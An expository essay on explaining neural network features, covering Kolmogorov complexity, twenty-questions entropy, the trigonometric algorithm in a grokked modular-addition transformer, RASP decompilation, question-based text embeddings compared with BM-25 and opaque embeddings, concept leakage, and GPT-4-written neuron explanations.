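Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this idea independently in the 1960s. They also found the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

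|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in another. Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. So the shortest U program for x is longer than the shortest V program for x by at most roughly the length of the interpreter, and the same holds with the languages swapped.

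The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can be larger than a short question. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A 100-character question takes only 800 bits in a standard text file, so a difference of that size could easily change which of two short questions counts as shorter.

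The invariance theorem doesn't require the languages to be reasonable, either. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any chosen string simple by changing an existing language in a single respect, so that a very short program produces the string that previously needed a long one. The theorem still holds for the old and new languages because the constant can be arbitrarily large, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this a "fundamental problem" for short sequences.

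Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Bédard introduces the reason through Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a description of only nineteen syllables. If a program could compute the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But this longer program would itself describe that string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So researchers who fail to find a short program for a feature usually can't rule out that one exists.

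### How few functions have short descriptions

A change of language can shorten the description of any one feature, but it can't do this for many features at once. For twenty texts, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible yes/no functions. Only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than ten bits (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512), and each describes at most one function. So in any language, at most about 0.1% of the functions have a description shorter than ten bits, although listing all twenty answers takes only twenty bits.

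For larger collections, the same count shows that fewer than one function in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than its lookup table. With a thousand texts, for example, fewer than one function in 10^30 has a description more than 100 bits shorter. So for nearly all functions, the table is close to the shortest possible description.

However, a network's features are not a random sample of all functions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, or about two billion bits at sixteen bits each. A program that contains these weights can compute any of the model's features. On ten-token texts, each of these features therefore has a description of about two billion bits, while its table has about 10^47 bits. The counting argument doesn't rule out a short description for a given neuron. It does show that short descriptions are scarce, so one that fits a neuron on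 many texts is unlikely to do so by luck, provided that nobody adapted the language to the neuron.

### Twenty simple questions

Instead of one long question, we can ask several simple ones in turn, as in the game of twenty questions. Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, point out that twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2^20 objects. If some objects are likelier than others, a good questioner needs fewer questions on average. Entropy measures how few:

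H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over the objects and p is the probability of each. In one of Bédard's examples, eight horses have winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Somebody who asks about the four favourites in turn, and then halves the remaining group twice, needs two questions on average to identify the winner. If all eight horses were equally likely to win, it would take three.

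No strategy can average fewer than H questions. Huffman coding achieves the best possible average, which is always below H + 1, but its questions may concern arbitrary groups, such as "Is it horse 2, 3, 5 or 8?" In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2017) put the objects in order and allowed only two simpler kinds of question, "Is x less than c?" and "Is x equal to c?" If the most likely object has a probability of at least 0.3, they ask whether x is that object. Otherwise they ask the "less than" question that divides the probability most evenly. They repeat this with the objects that remain after each answer. They proved that this strategy takes at most H + 1 questions on average, whatever the probabilities.

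The equality questions are necessary. Suppose the answer is one of three objects, and almost certainly the middle one. The entropy is then close to zero, and "Is it the middle one?" nearly always identifies the answer in one question, but finding it with comparisons alone takes two.

Matching Huffman coding exactly for every possible set of probabilities requires a far larger stock of questions. Dagan and colleagues proved that about 1.25^n questions are enough for n objects, and that some values of n require that many. For 100 objects, this is roughly five billion questions, compared with 197 comparisons and equality questions, and the larger stock saves at most one question per game on average. Each of the five billion would be whether the object belongs to a randomly chosen group, and Dagan and colleagues don't consider such questions natural. Filmus and Mehalel (2021) showed in *Optimal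 sets of questions for Twenty Questions* that other values of n require somewhat fewer, but never fewer than about 1.236^n. If the questioner can accept an average slightly above the optimum, the stock needs to grow only as a power of n.

Simple questions are also shorter to state. With a million objects, specifying a comparison or an equality question takes about 21 bits, while specifying a question about an arbitrary group can take around a million bits.

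Asking only "Is x equal to c?" takes far more questions. With 2^20 equally likely objects, comparisons find the right one in 20 questions, but guessing one object at a time takes about 524,000 on average. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (Rioul, 2021) proves that the average number of guesses always exceeds 2^H/e + 1/2, where H is the entropy and e is about 2.718. The number of guesses therefore grows at least exponentially with the entropy, while the number of unrestricted questions stays close to the entropy. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) draws the same contrast. Questions like "Is this text, token for token, the following one?" make every feature phrasable, but they have the form "Is x equal to c?", so they are a very inefficient way to find out which text one has.

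A question about whether one thing comes before another is only as meaningful as the order it uses. "Was she born before 1950?" is a sensible question because people already think of years as ordered. Texts can be ordered alphabetically, but knowing that a text comes before "man bites dog" in that order reveals almost nothing about its content.

### A short program that takes work to understand

Even a short program can be hard to understand. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received texts of the form "a b =" and had to predict the answer.

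Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it was accurate on these pairs and poor on the others, much like a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes over the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. They then studied the weights and activations to find out how it did the addition.

The network turned out to use trigonometry. For a few whole numbers k, it converts a and b into sines and cosines of the angles w_k a and w_k b, where w_k = 2πk/113. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b), using identities such as

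cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

with x = w_k a and y = w_k b.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(w_k(a + b − c)). All the cosines equal 1 when c is correct and some are lower when it is wrong, so wrong answers get lower scores. The main network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly. The algorithm would fit in a few lines of code, but a person who didn't know the identities could run those lines without seeing why they add numbers.

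Individual features are stranger still. One direction in the network's activations closely follows a multiple of cos(w₄₂(a + b)). If we count the feature as yes when this cosine exceeds 0.9, it is yes when a + b, modulo 113, is one of these numbers:

0, 8, 16, 19, 27, 35, 43, 51, 54, 59, 62, 70, 78, 86, 94, 97, 105.

The formula is shorter than the list, and anyone with a calculator can apply it. But the question seems to have no use apart from explaining this network, and its purpose is clear only from its place in the whole algorithm.

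The program `(a + b) % 113` also gives the right answers, and it is shorter and much easier to understand. But it describes only what the network does as a whole, not the features inside. The task doesn't determine those features either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a model that generates images.

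### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Researchers have begun to automate this kind of analysis, often with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects positions in the text, another combines the information at those positions, and a third transforms the information at each position separately. RASP programs can also be used to test interpretability methods. Sun and Toneva explain that researchers can compile the programs into transformers and check whether a method finds the right explanation, which is known in advance. Two collections contain 121 and 86 such programs.

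Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. They first translated the whole network into a dialect of RASP. This translation is faithful if the component that rescales the activations behaves almost linearly, but it can have millions of lines. They then deleted the parts that made little difference to the output and tried to replace the remaining calculations with simple standard ones. They counted the program as a success if it matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of test inputs.

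They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting or copying. Others required the networks to learn which symbols may come next in a formal language, such as strings of correctly nested brackets.

| Type of task | Did the network also work on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
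| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Some programs became much shorter. One network finds the most frequent symbol in a string. Its first translation had 16,201,616 lines, and the final program had three. Those three lines compute how often each symbol occurs, use these frequencies as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

The success rates in the table are somewhat inflated because Huang, Bakalova and colleagues for each task selected the network that worked best on longer inputs. They also fixed one design for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten networks per task from different random starts. They recovered programs from 56 of these 80 networks, including all ten for three of the tasks but only one for counting from one number to another.

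The number of lines also understates how long a program is, because a line can contain a large table of numbers. One line of the sorting program uses a table with an entry for every pair of the 150 possible numbers, or about 22,500 in all. The researchers could still interpret the table by plotting it, since the entries are highest where one number is slightly larger than the other. All of these networks were small, and each learned a single task. The researchers think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, though it might express parts of one.

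Parity was among the failures. The network answered correctly on 93.9% of inputs of up to 50 tokens, but on only 67.5% of those with 51 to 100 tokens and 63.2% of those with 101 to 150, where guessing would get about half right. So the network does not compute parity. The question "Is the number of ones even?" is easy to understand, but using it to predict the network's answers would fail more than a third of the time on the longest inputs.

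### A short question that needs a large program

"Is this sarcastic?" is three words long, and most adults can answer it for most texts, but nobody knows a short program that answers it as well. A program that searches for "yeah, right" is short, but it misses most sarcasm and sometimes flags sincere texts. The programs that do well are language models, which can have billions of weights.

The question can be so short because the reader supplies the knowledge needed to answer it. To recognise "Lovely weather" as sarcastic, a reader may need to know that it is raining, that the speaker dislikes rain, and that people sometimes say the opposite of what they mean. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(x|y), fits this situation. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also use y. If y contains everything a competent reader knows, sarcasm may have a very short description,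 but without y the description has to include that knowledge.

The question about unit 4,312 relies on the network in the same way. But the person who wants an explanation knows English and doesn't know what the network computes. A useful explanation therefore has to be short given what the person knows, not just given the network.

The simplicity of English questions and programs is hard to compare. A three-word question can seem simpler than a 500-line program partly because the comparison leaves out the person or language model who must answer the question. A Python program also needs an interpreter, but the interpreter is far smaller than a large language model and gives the same answer every time, whereas two people may disagree about whether a text is sarcastic.

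## Question-based embeddings compared with word lists and opaque embeddings

Language models have made it practical to answer hundreds of English questions about every text in a collection. Researchers can therefore compare the answers with older ways of representing texts as numbers, such as word lists and opaque embeddings. If the questions miss something that word lists or opaque embeddings keep, the answers should give worse predictions or search results.

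### How QA-Emb works

The method that Benara and colleagues introduced, QA-Emb, has three steps. First, a large language model (GPT-4) writes yes/no questions suited to a task. Second, smaller language models read each text and answer every question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Third, a linear model learns to predict some quantity from the answers. If the answers are a₁, a₂, …, a_d, the prediction is

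w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d,

where training sets the weights w. A penalty on large weights makes the model less likely to fit noise.

There are far too many yes/no questions to search them all for the set that predicts best, so Benara and colleagues used six prompts to have GPT-4 write candidates. In one prompt they asked for questions that could classify sentences from a first-person story, in another they told it to draw on neuroscience and psychology, and in a third they included sentences from the data. This produced 674 questions, and a selection procedure could then remove those that added little. A poor result with these questions would therefore be only indirect evidence about English questions in general.

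### Predicting brain activity

The main test used brain scans of three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. The scanning method, fMRI, tracks changes in blood flow in small regions called voxels, about 100,000 per person. For each moment in a story, the language models answered the questions about the preceding ten words. Benara and colleagues fitted the linear model to about 80 stories and used it to predict brain responses to two others.

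The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.116, where 1 would be perfect. That is low, but fMRI is noisy and many voxels have little to do with language, so comparisons between methods are more informative. QA-Emb did 26% better than Eng1000, a word-based representation whose 985 features each measure how strongly the text's words are associated with one particular word. It did 5% better than an opaque embedding from BERT, a 2018 language model, and 7% worse than the best embedding from the larger LLaMA models.

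For one of the three people, 29 questions beat all 985 word features, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. (Benara and colleagues give the number of questions as 35 in slides for the conference version.) The question with the largest weights was whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief. Another question was whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location, and a third was whether it "references" one. The weights of these two location questions are almost equal. A linear model of this kind tends to split the weight between questions with similar answers, so anyone who looked at only one of them would underestimate how much locations matter.

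Question-based embeddings later outperformed opaque ones in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 35 of 606 questions and tested them on eight people, five of whom had played no part in the selection. The 35 questions did 12.0% better on average than embeddings from LLaMA.

The 35 answers can distinguish at most 2^35 texts (about 34 billion), far fewer than the number of possible ten-word texts, so their better predictions don't mean they contain more information than an opaque embedding. But an opaque embedding can have thousands of entries, each needing its own weights, and a few hours of noisy data may not be enough to estimate those weights well. With only five stories to learn from, about 75 minutes of data, the questions' lead over the best alternative grew to 43.4%. A small set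 of relevant questions can therefore work better for a particular prediction even though it discards nearly everything else about the text.

### Finding documents

A search engine can't discard as much, because it has to tell thousands of documents apart. Benara and colleagues took 4,000 queries and 5,210 documents from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and texts that answer them. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions, and LLaMA-3 8B answered them for every query and document. The researchers used a quarter of the queries to learn one weight per question and tested the system on the rest.

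For each query, the system ranks the documents by how similar their lists of numbers are to the query's. The query scores 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

| Representation | Number of features | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 27,677 | 0.37 |
| Two-word runs | 197,924 | 0.39 |
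| Three-word runs | 444,403 | 0.39 |
| Questions | 2,000 | 0.45 |
| BM-25 | 27,677 | 0.77 |
| BM-25 and questions | 29,677 | 0.80 |

Replacing single words with three-word sequences gives sixteen times as many features, and more specific ones, but raises the score by only 0.02, about the size of the statistical error. This is probably because a query and the document that answers it seldom share three words in a row. The 2,000 questions score higher than all three lists. From these rows alone, one might conclude that English questions capture more of a text than its words do.

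BM-25 rules out that conclusion, because it uses the same 27,677 words as the first row and scores 0.77. It is a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed for search engines in the 1990s. In a common version, each query word that appears in a document adds

IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A))

to the document's score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length. The constants k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

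IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word.

Suppose the query is "what is the capital of Mongolia". The document "What is the point of learning the piano" shares four words with it, while "Mongolia has its capital at Ulaanbaatar" shares only two, so an unweighted word list ranks the piano document higher. Weighting words by IDF can correct this. In a collection of 5,210 documents, a word that appears in 4,000 has an IDF of about 0.26, and a word that appears in five has an IDF of about 6.85. If "Mongolia" is that rare and the four shared words are that common, "Mongolia" outweighs all four together.

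The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and document length. In a document of average length, a word that occurs ten times counts only about twice as much as a word that occurs once. A single occurrence counts for less in a long document, where chance matches are more likely. Benara and colleagues didn't test these adjustments separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from rarity alone.

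The words in a text thus carry a lot of content that a list of questions about which words are present doesn't use. The word lists in the table appear to record counts as well as presence, so presence alone might do even worse. Part of what BM-25 adds comes from outside the text, since the rarity of "Mongolia" depends on the other documents.

The questions' score of 0.45 also doesn't measure all the information in their answers, since a better way of comparing the answers might raise it. Still, the gap to 0.77 is large, probably because two thousand questions about topics and purposes are unlikely to include one about Ulaanbaatar, whereas a word list has an entry for every word in the collection. Adding the questions to BM-25 raises its score to 0.80, so they do contribute some information of their own.

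### Questions that tell similar texts apart

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, blame the weakness of such embeddings partly on generic questions. Their system, CQG-MBQA, is designed to produce more specific ones. It first uses an opaque embedding to sort 6.8 million texts into 5,000 groups of similar texts. It then gives a language model six texts from one group, 18 from neighbouring groups and 18 from elsewhere, and prompts it to write questions whose answer is yes for the six and no for the others.

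Sun and colleagues illustrate this with animals. The question "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, and also from giraffes and deer. Neither "Does it live in water?" nor "Is it a mammal?" does this on its own. The answer to the echolocation question is also yes for bats, which weren't in the original groups.

In early trials, the language model often wrote questions that joined two conditions instead of finding what the six texts had in common. The proof that every feature is phrasable uses the same method on a larger scale, joining as many texts as necessary with "or". Sun and colleagues therefore told the model to avoid "and" and "or" unless necessary. After removing weak questions and near-duplicates, they had 9,614 left.

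CQG-MBQA averaged 30.30 across seven search collections, compared with 47.97 for BM-25, 60.00 for the opaque embedding and 23.95 for an unweighted list of tokens. Scores are out of 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

The results vary widely between datasets. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument, the questions scored 47.75, close to BM-25's 49.28 and well above the token list's 34.25. On SciFact, which concerns scientific claims, the token list scored 47.36 and the questions only 32.80, even though the list's tokens were unweighted. A scientific claim may name a particular protein or drug, and the token list can match that name exactly.

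Sun and colleagues also tried questions in the style of QA-Emb, which scored only 17.03, below the token list. In the earlier result, where questions beat words, Benara and colleagues had asked for questions about search queries and learned a weight for each, whereas Sun and colleagues used one general set for every collection. Whether questions beat a bare word list therefore depends on how well the questions suit the task.

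On other tasks, English questions come closer to opaque embeddings. When Sun and colleagues compared the systems with human ratings of sentence similarity, CQG-MBQA scored 77.60, the token list 56.22 and the opaque embedding 85.93. Judging whether two sentences have similar meanings seems to require fewer rare details than finding a particular document.

### How many questions a person must read

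Sun and colleagues measure the effort of interpreting a similarity score by counting the questions whose answer is yes for both texts. For a pair of sentences, CQG-MBQA has 449 such questions on average, compared with 1,467 for the QA-Emb-style questions and six for the token list. Reading the 449 questions at five seconds each would take 37 minutes. People may understand each question, but few could reason with all 449 at once.

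The number of questions is also an imperfect measure of effort. A hundred questions joined with "or" would count as one, although the result would be harder to understand. The instruction to avoid "and" and "or" makes such questions less likely, but the count doesn't penalise them.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, tried to reduce the number of questions by arranging them in levels, from broad to specific. They divided the same kind of text collection into 40 groups, divided each group into five, and repeated the five-way split twice more. At each level, they generated questions much as Sun and colleagues did. The table shows the three most specific levels.

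| Representation | Number of questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| Opaque embedding | none | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

The 861 questions at level 2 achieve 94% of level 4's score on sentence similarity, but only 53% of its score on search. Level 4 itself scores well below BM-25, which gets 43.23 on the same six search collections. Oda and colleagues recommend level 3 as the best balance, because level 4 gives people many more questions to read for a small improvement. On search, however, moving from level 3 to level 4 adds more than four points.

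Their other way to save effort is to calculate similarity with the specific questions but show people broader ones. A separate language model pairs each specific question with the broader question it is most likely to imply. Many specific questions share the same broader question, so people have fewer to read, and the similarity scores stay the same. This loses some fidelity, since people no longer see the questions that produced the score. A yes to the specific question also doesn't always imply a yes to the broader one. In one example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", although an article about depression might not discuss anatomy.

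Oda and colleagues then tested whether specific questions do better than broad ones when the number of questions is the same. They randomly sampled as many questions from the deeper levels as there were at the broader levels, and compared the results on sentence similarity. When an answer counted as yes only if the system gave it a probability above 70%, the broad questions did better, especially when there were few of them. With a threshold of 30%, there was little difference.

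The researchers' explanation is that under a strict threshold, the answer to a specific question is nearly always no. If the answer is yes for 1% of texts, it carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if it is yes for half of them. The comparison may also favour the broad questions, because the researchers generated them to cover the whole collection, while a random sample of specific questions leaves gaps. A carefully chosen set might do better.

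### How accurate the answers are

All these embeddings depend on a machine to answer the questions, and QA-Emb's models misclassified most texts from other quantitative fields as math research. In the brain experiment, such errors may have little effect on the predictions. Benara and colleagues trained a single smaller model to predict all 674 answers, and it matched the original answers only 88.5% of the time, but the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines many answers, so individual errors matter less, and good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the answers are right.

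CQG-MBQA uses a similar shortcut to save money. Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million texts in MS MARCO would cost about $245,000. Instead, they collected GPT-4o-mini's answers on about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small network for each question to predict the answer from the text's opaque embedding. This reduced the cost to about $41.

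The network's predicted answers matched GPT-4o-mini's 96% of the time on new texts, but always answering no would have matched 88% of the time. The network's yes predictions matched only 74% of the time, and the yes answers are the ones people read to understand a similarity score. The network also predicted yes for about 4% of the questions that should have been answered no. If that rate held in general, a text with 9,000 such questions would get about 360 false yeses. The true number may be lower for most texts, because many of the test texts were similar to those for which the questions were written.

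GPT-4o-mini can also be wrong, and the small networks copy its mistakes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the system answers yes to whether a study of cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people is "aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions". A strict reader might say no, since old age isn't a neurological condition. The answer seems to reflect a related topic more than the exact wording of the question.

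### Information that the question doesn't mention

A wrong answer can still carry useful information. If a model answers yes to "Is the input about math research?" for nearly every quantitative text, its answers are a good guide to whether a text is quantitative, even though they are a poor guide to whether it is about math research. An embedding could use these answers to group chemistry papers together, but a person who trusted the question would think the papers were about math research.

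Researchers call this leakage, and they have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict human-understandable concepts, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly, and then use only the concepts to predict something else, such as the species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition. Let C be the true answer for a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the thing to predict. There is leakage about Y when

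I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The mathematics question satisfies this if Y is whether a text is quantitative.

Leakage is easiest when the answers are probabilities. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model used only two concepts to determine whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It did much better than chance because the probabilities preserved some of the structure of the images. If one concept were "Is this a 4?", for example, a 9 might get a higher probability than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

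The concepts may not even need to be meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in image classifiers with random weighted sums of a network's activations. Meaningful concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones. This is because, if m numbers determine the activations, m random weighted sums are normally enough to solve for those numbers, so the final classifier still has all the information in the activations.

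*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the concept names in a bird classifier with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The classifier could still identify birds correctly from one or two of these concepts, because its training labels depended on which species each concept belonged to and so revealed the species whatever the phrase meant. CQG-MBQA avoids this problem because GPT-4o-mini reads each text before answering.

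Question-based embeddings usually turn each probability into 0 or 1. This removes information from each answer, but thousands of answers together can still leak information from an opaque embedding. Suppose each text's opaque embedding is an arrow from a shared starting point. A random cut through that point divides the space in two, and the "question" is which side the arrow is on. If the angle between two arrows is θ degrees, a random cut separates them with probability θ/180. We can therefore use the share of cuts that separate two texts to estimate the angle between their arrows, which the opaque embedding uses to measure similarity. With 9,614 cuts, the typical error would be less than one degree.

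So 9,614 meaningless yes/no answers could nearly reproduce the search results of the opaque embedding, which scored 60.00. CQG-MBQA scored 30.30, which suggests that its answers don't leak the whole embedding, though they could still leak part of it. Random cuts would be a useful control for these systems, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Oda and colleagues report one.

There is some reason to suspect partial leakage. If two similar texts get the same wrong answers, their embeddings become more similar, so mistakes can improve the score. Oda and colleagues found that performance peaked when the system counted any probability above about 30% as a yes. They warn that people may disagree with more of the yeses when the threshold is low. The embedding may therefore perform best at a threshold that makes its answers less accurate.

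Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. They used artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes, for which they knew the true concepts and the rule linking concepts to classes. In one model, 85% of the concept predictions were right, and a classifier trained on them was almost perfect. But when they replaced this classifier with the correct rule, accuracy fell to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The trained classifier had learned to use the concept scores in a way that had little to do with the concepts they were named after.

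They also found that random mistakes in the training labels did little harm, even when they affected 25% of the labels, because such mistakes tend to cancel out. Consistent mistakes, such as a language model labeling most chemistry papers as mathematics, don't cancel out.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because a list of concepts is usually incomplete. A model that can use only "stripes" and "fur", for example, can't reliably recognise a reptile. Extra information can make the model more accurate, and if its predictions still improve when a person corrects a concept, they depend partly on the concepts. This is a good defence of leakage if the aim is accurate prediction, but information that gets in by another route shouldn't count towards how much English questions can capture.

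In the brain experiments, Singh and colleagues checked more directly whether the weights reflected the questions' content. They created new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one of the 35 questions, such as whether the text mentions a specific location, and measured one person's brain responses. If the weight for locations reflected something else, a paragraph full of locations shouldn't produce the predicted pattern. The measured and predicted patterns were positively correlated for 33 of the 35 questions. The average correlation was only 0.16 across the whole cortex, but 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best.

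## Short explanations of neurons compared with a table of tokens

A question-based embedding turns the answers to English questions into numbers. For a neuron, we start with the number and have to find a question that fits it. In 2023, OpenAI tried to do this automatically for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The researchers compared their short English explanations with a far longer description, a table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

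### How GPT-4 explained and simulated neurons

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on many 64-token excerpts and recorded how active each neuron was at every token. As Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, GPT-4, a much larger model, then received the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Next, acting as the simulator, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that the explanation does not help predict the activations.

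A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the simulated activations would do the same job inside the network. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter test that OpenAI also used. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2 XL's predictions of the next token change:

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean).

Here D(simulated) is the average change in the predictions when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(mean) is the average change when its mean activation replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves the predictions unchanged and 0 if it does no better than the mean. Because this test takes a lot of computation, the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

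Most explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.15, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Fewer than 1% of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs scored low too. Scores fell from the early layers to the later ones.

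### One question for each token

The rival description is a lookup table that stores the neuron's mean activation on each token. To predict the activation at some point in a text, one looks up the token there and ignores everything before it. If m_t is the mean activation on token t, and x is the text up to and including the current token, the prediction is

Σ m_t × [is t the last token of x?],

where the sum runs over all tokens and the bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table is therefore a set of 50,257 questions of the form "Is this token X?", each with its own weight. Anyone can answer them, and exactly one answer is yes.

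On the texts used to compute the table, storing each token's mean activation gives the highest correlation with the neuron that any prediction based on the current token alone can reach. So an explanation that mentions only the current token, such as "the word 'stop'", can't score higher than the table. An explanation that beats a table built from enough text must include something true about the context. One of OpenAI's researchers used token baselines in this way to look for less trivial neurons, and found some that respond to similes.

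The table is also very long. Tables for all 307,200 neurons would contain over 15 billion numbers, about ten times the number of weights in GPT-2 XL, and would still leave out all the context.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write explanations from the highest entries in each table, and compared these summaries' scores with those of the table and the original explanations in each layer. A summary can't restore the context that the table leaves out, and it replaces thousands of numbers with a phrase. Its one advantage is that it covers tokens too rare to have reliable entries. If the table has high values for six days of the week and too little data on Thursday, the summary "days of the week" still includes Thursday.

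But that guess can be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron that GPT-4 had explained with this phrase. It was active on "Wednesday" in one of their sentences and inactive on "Thursday" in another.

### Where context defeats the table

A token table works best for a neuron that always responds to the same few tokens. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI looked for such cases among the SAE features of a GPT-2 model. The researchers put a token that activates a feature among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. In the earlier layers, a substantial share of features stayed active, so the surrounding words hardly mattered for these features.

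Other neurons depend on the surrounding words. OpenAI found a neuron that responds to "don't stop". Pichat and colleagues list others from the same project, including one that responds to "had" when it introduces a hypothetical, one that responds to "together" after "get", and one that responds to a break in a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

Suppose a neuron is fully active on "stop" after "don't" and inactive everywhere else. The table has to give every "stop" the same value. Since "stop" is a fairly rare word, the table's correlation with the neuron is close to the square root of the share of occurrences of "stop" that follow "don't". The correlation is about 0.32 if that share is one in ten, and about 0.71 if it is one in two. The second score is fairly high, even though the table is wrong about half of the occurrences of "stop".

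In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues measured how well such tables perform in each layer of a different model, which has six layers of 3,072 neurons. They built a table for each neuron from ten excerpts on which it was highly active, and tested the table on ten others. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They also built a second table, which stored each token with the five tokens before it.

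In the results below, precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of actual firings that the table predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Layer | Single tokens: precision | Single tokens: recall | Single tokens: F1 | Six-token runs: precision | Six-token runs: recall | Six-token runs: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
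| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

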